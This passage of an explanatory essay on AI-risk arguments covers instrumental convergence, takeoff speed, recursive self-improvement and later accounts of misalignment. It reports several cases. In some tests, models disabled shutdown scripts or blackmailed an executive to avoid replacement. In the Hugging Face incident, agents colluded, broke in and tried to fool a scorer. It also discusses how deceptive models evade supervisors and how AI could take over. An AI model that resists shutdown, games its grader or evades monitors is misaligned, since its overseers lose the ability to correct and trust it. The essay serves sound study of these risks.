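Without that advantage, Carlsmith finds the argument much less clear. He recommends working on both an AI's motives and its options, as societies do when they teach children that stealing is wrong and also lock their doors. The analysis answers part of Thorstad's criticism by explaining when an agent that finds power useful would pursue it. Carlsmith does not estimate how ambitious or reluctant real systems will be.

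### Tests on language models

Researchers have tried to measure this by giving language models opportunities to misbehave. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research had models solve simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the script to finish the problems, even when instructed not to interfere. In the worst case this happened in 97% of runs.

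The rate depended heavily on the wording and position of the instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models complied when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more and were not trying to survive. The models still removed an obstacle to finishing a task, which is a weak form of instrumental convergence. The experiments give little support to a different and more worrying explanation, that the models had a desire to exist.

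Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), tested 16 models from several companies by putting them in charge of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the emails contain an executive's plan to replace the model that afternoon and evidence that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80%. In other versions, some models acted harmfully when there was only a threat of replacement or only a conflict over goals.

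The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail an obvious way out and left few others, which limits what can be concluded from the percentages. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The model may behave worse when it thinks the stakes are real, or scenarios convincing enough to pass as real may also have led it further into the story. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised this field of research in 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

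Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that criticism in *Propensity Inference*, a study done at the UK AI Security Institute. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would not approve of. In one, the model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features of each workplace independently and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models.

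Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. They included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether someone threatened to replace the model. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to act independently or avoid misaligned behaviour. To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much better they could predict misbehaviour using only the strategic features (A), only the others (B), or all twelve (C). They calculated the strategic share as:

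(A − B + C) / 2C

For example, hypothetical improvements of 60, 50 and 100 would give a share of 55%. The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with usable results, with an average slightly above half. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

Stated goals and goal conflicts had the most consistent strategic effects. Where either had a substantial effect, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. More capable models, especially the Claude 4.5 models, also tended to react more strongly to goal conflict, but some of these reactions may be harmless. In a scenario about buying computer chips, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email as instructed, which the researchers counted as misbehaviour.

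Whether misbehaviour would work had only a small effect on what the models did. A believer in instrumental convergence would find this the least expected result, because an agent that hides a message to prevent its replacement should care a great deal about whether hiding it will work. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models were responding more to the most noticeable parts of the story than to consequences. They caution that the models may have missed the descriptions of whether an action would work, which were subtler than those of threats and conflicts.

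The study is better controlled than its predecessors but has some of the same weaknesses. The researchers typically saw no misbehaviour at first and had to adjust the workplaces until some appeared. Some models also said they thought they were being tested. The researchers admit they don't know whether a strategic share of half is high or low. The result does suggest that a model's situation and apparent goals influence its misconduct, though less than Bostrom's thesis predicts for a superintelligence and more than random error would produce.

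### What the agents at Hugging Face wanted

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026 offer evidence from outside a staged scenario. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on the incident, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounted an early explanation of the motive, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and private reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that a flaw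 in the test made impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but thought the automatic scorer would check how they got those answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR counted 533 agents as already active on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. The agents recognised that what they were doing was outside their task and unethical, but according to METR they joined anyway because they thought the research on cheating would be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This is a serious difficulty for Thorstad's suggestion that moral understanding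 will keep such systems from dangerous plans.

The incident supports his second claim better than his third. The agents pursued information, access and allies because these might help them pass a test, as Bostrom would have predicted. But the main motives METR describes were scoring well and helping other agents, not survival or lasting power. Some agents risked ruining their own runs to gather information for the group. Other agents had recruited them by arguing that they had no score left to lose, since they had already seen an answer they were not supposed to have. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive for self-preservation, but it fits the view that survival matters only when it is useful for something else.

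Carlsmith's analysis also fits the case fairly well. An agent with an impossible task could expect to gain nothing by continuing honestly, and one that thought its score was already lost had little to fear from failure. Knowing that the attack was wrong did not create enough reluctance to outweigh these incentives. OpenAI had evidently trained agents that would go to great lengths to score well, but METR's inquiry did not cover how training had produced that tendency, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. METR also relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, and it describes those systems as often unreliable.

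Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested in the comments that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This explanation fits the theory of instrumental convergence, which never required any motive beyond trying very hard to reach a goal.

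## Fast takeoff and the single chance to get it right

After the attack on Hugging Face, people could still read the agents' messages, work out what had gone wrong and try to prevent it from happening again. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubted that this would be possible with a superintelligence, because they expected takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, to be over before anyone could learn from a mistake.

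Speed also explained how a single machine could defeat everybody else. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both projects' systems double in ability every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as able as the rival's. If the systems double in ability every week, six months contains 26 doublings, and the leader's system is about 67 million times as able. Bostrom called a lead large enough to take control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Without a sudden jump, rivals, governments and other AI systems might be strong enough to stop a machine that went wrong.

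### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

But a machine that is better at research may face harder research problems. Suppose each generation is twice as good at research as the one before. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the gaps between generations shrink from 12 months to nine, and then to less than seven. If each takes three times as much, the gaps grow from 12 months to 18, and then to 27. For this reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably"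 follow.

Bostrom put the same issue into a relation in *Superintelligence*. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O grows with I. If O = cI, the outcome depends on what happens to R (c and k are constants):

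| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Growth of I |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with I (R = kI) | c/k | A straight line |
| Stays constant (R = k) | (c/k) × I | Exponential |
| Falls as 1/I (R = k/I) | (c/k) × I² | Without limit in finite time |

With falling recalcitrance, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the next three take four, two and one, and the infinite series of doublings ends after 16 months. No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, so the formula must stop applying at some point, but it could describe a very fast rise until then.

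According to a *Summary* of a paper by Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom considered falling recalcitrance because past progress in hardware and software suggested a doubling every 18 months. If people achieved that with constant effort, recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I. Adding the machine's own growing effort then produces the explosive case. In Bostrom's version, according to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the first doubling takes 7.5 months, the system reaches a thousand times its original intelligence by 17.9 months, and the formula gives an infinite value at 18 months. These figures fit a system that starts out contributing as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined.

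Benthall complains that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities. This matters because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Exponential growth, for instance, becomes a straight line when measured in doublings.

### Hanson, Christiano and Garfinkel

Yudkowsky defended the idea of a sudden jump in 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. It became known as the AI-Foom Debate, after Yudkowsky's word for the jump, "foom". He thought a small team might find an insight that let one system improve itself far beyond the rest of the world. Hanson thought that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which different groups develop and trade, so no single project would get very far ahead. But he also thought machine intelligence might eventually make the world economy double in weeks or months, since farming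 and industry had each made it grow many times faster. They disagreed mainly about whether one project would capture that growth.

People who expect a sudden jump in AI capability often appeal to human evolution. Chimpanzees make only the simplest tools, and our ancestors could once do little more. Few generations and perhaps few mutations separate those ancestors from the humans who went to the moon. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so it could leave a useful improvement unused for a long time. Companies do compete to make AI useful, he argued, so they would probably build a slightly worse version of any impressive system first.

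Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be an enormous change, but people would have warning of it.

In a 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel objected that the classic arguments assume a "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI stays narrow and fairly unimportant until somebody suddenly has a system with roughly the abilities of a human mind. He treated whether such a system would then quickly become superintelligent as a separate question. Writers had discussed that later jump at length, but he could not recall anything in *Superintelligence* that argued directly that human-level AI would arrive so suddenly.

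His alternative was a "smooth expansion", in which AI systems take over more tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be far better than people at most things, and other powerful systems would exist. People could extrapolate from trends and use earlier systems to help make later ones safe. They would also see crude deception before skilled deception. Garfinkel recalled a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be touching the object.

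He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. He also thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that technological change would eventually become radically faster. Like Christiano, he doubted that the change would be sudden more than he doubted that it would be large.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks even the growth assumed to follow human-level AI needs much better evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one.

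Rapid growth can also stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from that period implied it would become infinite in 2026. Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion must explain why growth would stay fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary exponential growth may not be fast enough, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold.

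His best example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up that pace only by spending vastly more on research.

The same figures can support the other side. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, a roughly two-million-fold increase, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose only 18-fold. If research effort had grown in proportion to capacity, as it might if computers were doing the research, it would have grown far more than the rising difficulty required. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an explosion. But a computer with twice the capacity is not twice as good a researcher, and Thorstad argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. Both arguments depend on how much each improvement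 adds to research ability.

### Pinker, Alexander and the measurement of intelligence

That question assumes that intelligence comes in degrees. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputed this in a 2026 open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. In a passage Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker objects that pessimists treat intelligence as a single power and extrapolate it from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

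Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs nothing more precise. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a benchmark. He accepts that AI is "spiky", meaning much better at some tasks than others, but expects even its weakest abilities to pass the human level as progress continues.

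He also cites a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. It may be hard to say whether a tall, thin man is bigger than a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

Alexander is right that an ambiguous quantity can still support clear comparisons, and Pinker's own forecasts have held up poorly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not infer that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. However, showing that one system is more intelligent than another does not establish how quickly the better one can improve itself. A general factor in test scores summarizes past models, and the abilities that matter most for AI research might improve at a different rate.

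The point about experiments bears more directly on the speed of takeoff. Benthall developed a version of it by dividing skill at prediction into four parts: accuracy of computation, speed of computation, initial assumptions and data. A system can improve its accuracy only until it makes no errors, and its speed only up to the limit of its hardware. It can improve its initial assumptions only by learning, which requires data from the world. He concluded that a system could not become much better at prediction merely by rewriting itself. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a machine could reach superintelligence by thinking alone, without new data or hardware. It applies less to a company that supplies its AI with more of both, and the limits may lie far above human ability.

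### AI research by AI

AI has not developed as the brain-in-a-box scenario described. By 2026 AI systems were doing much commercial work, and governments and the public had watched them improve for years, although no system could do everything a person can. This supports Garfinkel, Christiano and Hanson against the early picture of a sudden breakthrough. It doesn't settle how long the later step to superintelligence would take, because nobody has observed that step.

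Developers are now trying to automate their own research, which is the process Good had in mind. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent. Code output per person has risen eightfold. According to a broader index that Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. All these figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

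The speedup from automating part of a process depends on how much of the work still has to be done at the old pace. If AI did 26% of the steps instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast. With 90% of the steps automated, it would be ten times as fast, and with 99%, a hundred times. On this simple model, steady progress in automation would produce little acceleration for years and then a great deal.

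Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure each influence by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Let s be the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, a the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities, and b the effect of better capabilities on the discovery of algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if:

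s + a × b > 1

In most industries s is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The product a × b is the extra feedback from AI helping with the research. With invented values of 0.5 for s, 0.8 for a and 0.5 for b, the total s + a × b is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If b rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and progress accelerates. The total could be below 1 even for a fully automated laboratory.

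The feedback from AI speeding up AI research can also weaken along the way. AI might be good at most of a researcher's work but lack the judgement to choose promising problems. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments and training, could also slow progress. The acceleration might remain narrow if systems became excellent at tuning algorithms without improving as much at other valuable work.

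Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate self-sustainingly only if each additional point on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI systems, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9%. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold one. By these figures, self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which people can misjudge.

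Two of the economists, writing in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), call the calibration very loose. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Good was wrong to think an intelligence explosion certain, but the evidence available in 2026 doesn't justify Thorstad's claim that it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

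### One attempt without a jump

Many researchers stopped relying on a sudden jump in the late 2010s, a shift that Tom Adamczewski documented, and some described catastrophes that would not need one. Yudkowsky now argues that people will get only one real attempt even if progress is gradual. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, says that a project has this property when a sufficiently bad failure leaves nobody able to try again. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

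One of his examples is the fall of France in 1940. France had spent years building the Maginot Line fortifications but left a gap at the Ardennes forest, because it expected an invading army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to arrive. The Germans got through faster. They crossed the border one battalion after another, so the invasion was gradual in a sense, but France could not use what it learned from the first battalion to rebuild its defences before the next one came.

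Another example is Viking 1, a lander NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it there, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive corrections. An AI developer's ability to retrain a system or shut it down is also a means of correcting errors, and it could fail too.

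Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI systems, but argues that every safe experiment differs from the dangerous case in at least one important way, because "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence". As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, a weak system's good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could defeat its makers, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion.

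The objections to a sudden jump don't refute this version, but it gives less basis for estimating how likely disaster is. Viking 1 landed successfully and worked for six years before the fatal update, so projects with one attempt can succeed. Yudkowsky would answer that NASA understood its spacecraft far better than developers understand their models.

Several commenters on the post said they already accepted the idea of a first critical attempt and disagreed about how much people can learn beforehand. One of them, apparently Sam Marks, thinks that each level of AI capability carries some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that research on weaker systems can substantially reduce it. Weaker systems could also do useful safety research themselves. He complains that Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation might fail but seldom addresses the best reasons for expecting it to work.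 The historical examples cannot resolve this disagreement, because they don't show how similar the last safe AI system will be to the first dangerous one.

Another commenter, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, agrees with Yudkowsky and expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI may build the next. If p is the chance of failure at each of n independent attempts, the chance of getting through all of them is:

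(1 − p)ⁿ

He would put the chance that a single attempt succeeds at about two in three if there were no other problems. Two such attempts would both succeed only four times in nine. Because the companies are competing and poorly understand their systems, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if they continue with their present plans.

Kokotajlo also explains how to make an attempt less critical or less of a first. Monitoring and layers of safeguards could keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe, and very realistic tests could make the real situation less new. Such tests are harder to arrange for AI than for rockets. A rocket will behave the same way with a dummy of the right weight in the astronaut's seat, but an AI system may recognise the test and behave differently.

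Both remedies take time, and gradual progress helps only if developers are willing to use the time it gives them. In several AI Futures Project war games, slightly superhuman AIs told the heads of their companies that they could not reliably align the next generation of AIs without slowing down. The players running the companies overruled them for fear of falling behind. These were role-playing exercises, so they show only that the players found such a decision believable.

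## How later authors rebuilt the whole argument

The assumption of a sudden jump in one system's abilities supported several other parts of the early case, so people who stopped believing in it had to rebuild the argument. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes this change. Adamczewski found that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, treats misalignment as the source of the danger, assumes such a jump, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely, meaning one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

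The jump in capability would give one system a decisive lead and leave no time for trial and error. It would also make a treacherous turn more plausible, because without it people would probably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

Later authors dropped different parts of the original argument. Christiano and Grace still focused on misalignment but no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, arguing that misaligned AI could gradually shift control of the future away from human values. Others set misalignment aside and worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values. Adamczewski thought these other risks were rarely existential, and that all the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's.

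In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) set out the early case as numbered premises, which they thought neither Bostrom nor Russell had done explicitly. The premises lead only to the conclusion that it is *possible* to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. Later authors tried to fill this gap by explaining why such a threat might actually arise.

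### Getting what one measures

Christiano thought the usual picture of disaster, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two other ways things could go wrong if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want.

The first failure comes from pursuing whatever is easy to measure. A political campaign can test many messages to find which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help him work out whether voting for her would lead to the society he wants. Machine learning makes it much easier to find persuasive messages but helps less with working out what Bob's vote would lead to.

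Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. The police could halve that number by preventing 500 crimes. They could also halve it by discouraging victims until only 30% of them come forward. If discouraging victims is cheaper, an AI rewarded for reducing recorded crime will tend to find ways to do that. (The numbers are invented, but Christiano uses the same example.)

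Christiano thought people would notice such problems and correct them for a while by choosing better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to help correct them, and developers would have to train that AI on measurable results too. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into believing their money was changing the world. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Christiano thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for some time.

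The second failure comes from systems that seek influence. Training searches through many possible systems and keeps those that perform well. A system that sought influence would perform well to get people to use it. This resembles deceptive alignment, but Christiano's argument doesn't require one powerful machine. His other examples of influence-seeking are corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, and he thought the pattern could spread through an economy of interacting systems.

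A small advantage in gaining influence could eventually matter a great deal. Suppose influence-seeking systems start with 1% of all influence, and the ratio of their influence to everyone else's grows by 10% a year. They will have half of all influence after about 48 years, or after about 11 if the ratio grows by 50% a year. People could prevent this by finding and removing such systems, but only while they understood the systems better than the systems understood people.

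Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as that was the best way to gain influence. Christiano expected this to change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or after a serious cyberattack. He also imagined a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

Christiano kept part of the early picture but dropped the sudden jump in AI capability, because he expected people to be using AI widely before it could overpower them. He thought much the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory if takeoff was fast enough.

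The main weakness of the second story is that, as Christiano acknowledged, nobody knows how often training would produce influence-seekers. He gave a counting argument for expecting them, that many goals lead to influence-seeking while the intended goal is a narrow target. But he also noted that training makes small changes to systems that already work, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence by pretending to have them. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

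A different problem with the first story is that, as Christiano admitted, people could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. One commenter complained that the essay sounded too mild. A Vox journalist had taken the first story to mean that people would become irrelevant rather than extinct, but by the time that happened the armies would be automated too, and whatever controlled them could use force.

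### A second species

Christiano described outcomes without setting out a complete argument for them. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tried to supply one in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). People control the world, he argued, because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better at this and don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. His argument has four steps:

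1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than they are.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. Many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals, and some of those goals will grow in scope when the systems meet new situations.
3. By default, the goals will differ from what people want, because human desires are complex and developers have inadequate tools for shaping an AI's goals.
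4. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future. Whether they succeed depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can understand and restrict it, and how well people cooperate.

In the second step, Ngo replaced the early claim that any sufficiently advanced agent will be coherent with an argument about what training rewards and how a system applies what it has learned to new situations. Ngo treated the speed of progress, which had been essential to Bostrom's argument, as one of several conditions that affect the last step.

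In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranked the steps by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was most confident of the first, followed by the fourth, the third, and the second. He still had good reason to doubt the second step in 2026, when Anthropic's reward-seeking model did not appear to have any goal beyond its current task.

He also worried that he had treated AI systems too much like people. But he did not see how to avoid this, because intelligence alone does not explain human success. People also had a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and anyone making a prediction about AI has to explain what would motivate it to use its intelligence in one way rather than another.

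Critics have questioned the comparison between species. A page by AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better than everyone at sums but doesn't dominate anybody. It adds that humans may owe their position less to individual cleverness than to culture, which lets them store knowledge and pass it on. Carlsmith has noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Unlike chimpanzees, humans can also shape the more intelligent species before it exists.

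Language models learn from an enormous store of human writing and would not have to build a culture from nothing, which makes the point about culture less reassuring. Still, these objections show that the comparison is a reason for caution, not evidence that AI will take control. Ngo borrowed an analogy from Stuart Russell to explain why a reason for caution might be enough to justify preparing. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people should prepare even if they doubted that the message was real or that the aliens were hostile.

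### From human feedback to power-seeking

Two years later, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) complained that most earlier writing used abstract concepts from older kinds of AI. They said the writing that did discuss modern neural networks was very informal and hardly used the technical research. They therefore asked what would happen if the method used to train modern language models, prediction followed by rewards based on human judgements, produced systems as capable as people.

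Ngo and his co-authors begin by arguing that human judges reward a model for looking harmless as well as for getting useful results, so a model can gain by hiding the harmful things it does to get those results. It will hide them more successfully if it has situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as what its supervisors check. When they asked GPT-4 difficult questions about subjects such as its own architecture and training, it answered 85% correctly. They also cite a much simpler precedent, in which digital organisms evolved to recognise a test, stop their unwanted behaviour during it, and resume it afterwards.

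Punishing a model when it is caught cheating may therefore teach it to cheat more subtly. A model might start with 100 ways to cheat, 90 crude and 10 subtle. If its supervisors catch 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones each round, and training removes whatever they catch, the first round removes 82% of the methods and leaves nine of each kind. The supervisors then catch only 50% of the remaining methods in the second round and 18% in the third. The model ends up with far fewer ways to cheat, but its supervisors will miss most of them.

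The second step is that the model learns to plan towards goals represented inside it, and that these goals apply more widely than its training did. Ngo and colleagues explain why greater ability would not correct a wrong goal. Suppose a system has one part that predicts the results of its actions and another that judges how good those results are. If its judgments are wrong, improving its predictions makes it better at pursuing the wrong thing.

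The third step is that a system with a wrong and wide-ranging goal would seek power and would have a reason to hide this during training. This step still depends on instrumental convergence, so the problems with that idea apply here too.

This argument gives researchers much more to test than the early case did. The first step has the best support from later experiments, which have found models that cheat and models that act on what they believe a grader rewards. The second step is weaker. Ngo and his co-authors said it was an important open question how far ordinary neural networks plan towards internal goals. They defended reasoning about such things before anyone had clearly observed them, because the danger might already be severe by the time clear evidence appeared.

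### Six premises and a probability

None of these arguments includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a probability for each premise of his argument. He wanted to avoid relying on utility functions, and he put less weight than some earlier writers on self-improving machines and on a single actor coming to dominate the world. But he thought the core of the case for AI risk had always been that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reasons to disempower people if their objectives were wrong.

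His premises concern systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the product of the probabilities up to and including that premise.

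| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
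| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith also gave reasons to doubt his argument. Collections of specialised systems might do most useful work without long-term planning, which would make the second premise false. He was unsure about the third because training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might succeed, and ordinary testing might reveal many faults. He doubted the fourth because he expected smaller accidents to give people warning. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, so even after that much damage people might still be able to prevent a complete loss of control.

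In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises' probabilities can produce such an increase. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five brings the product to 12%. Someone who is now certain of the first two premises and keeps his original figures for the rest would get about 10%.

Multiplying probabilities in this way can make a risk look smaller than it is, partly because people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. When they estimate the probability of the fifth premise, for example, they may picture today's institutions, although by that stage those institutions would already have failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage.

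People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If so, adding premises automatically lowers the final estimate. If someone gives every premise 80%, an argument with three premises comes out at 51%, one with six at 26% and one with twelve at 7%. Yudkowsky has called this kind of mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

A catastrophe might happen even if one of Carlsmith's premises were false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano similarly said that he could remove almost any single factor from his own account and some risk would remain. Carlsmith agreed that the product of his premises' probabilities was a lower bound for this reason, and thought he would add a percentage point or two.

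He also defended the method, arguing that some events require several things to happen and that an argument with fewer premises can hide this. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is very uncertain. Low guesses for every premise gave a product of about 1%, and high guesses gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He also pointed out that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. The estimate is useful mainly because readers can see which premise they disagree with. Thorstad's criticism applies mostly to the fourth and fifth premises, in which systems not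 only find power useful but pursue it to the point of disaster.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Bales and colleagues mention two ways AI systems could become powerful without being superintelligent. They would not have to seize power if people handed it to them, for example if armies let them control drones. Software is also easy to copy, so there could soon be a very large number of capable systems.

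In 2020, Ngo gave little weight to slow failures like Christiano's first story because hardly anyone had studied in depth how they would cause lasting harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave a much longer account, arguing that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves gradually and no system ever plots against anyone.

Kulveit and his co-authors begin with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions cannot work without people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies have to make things that people want. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative. They think this second reason is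 easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

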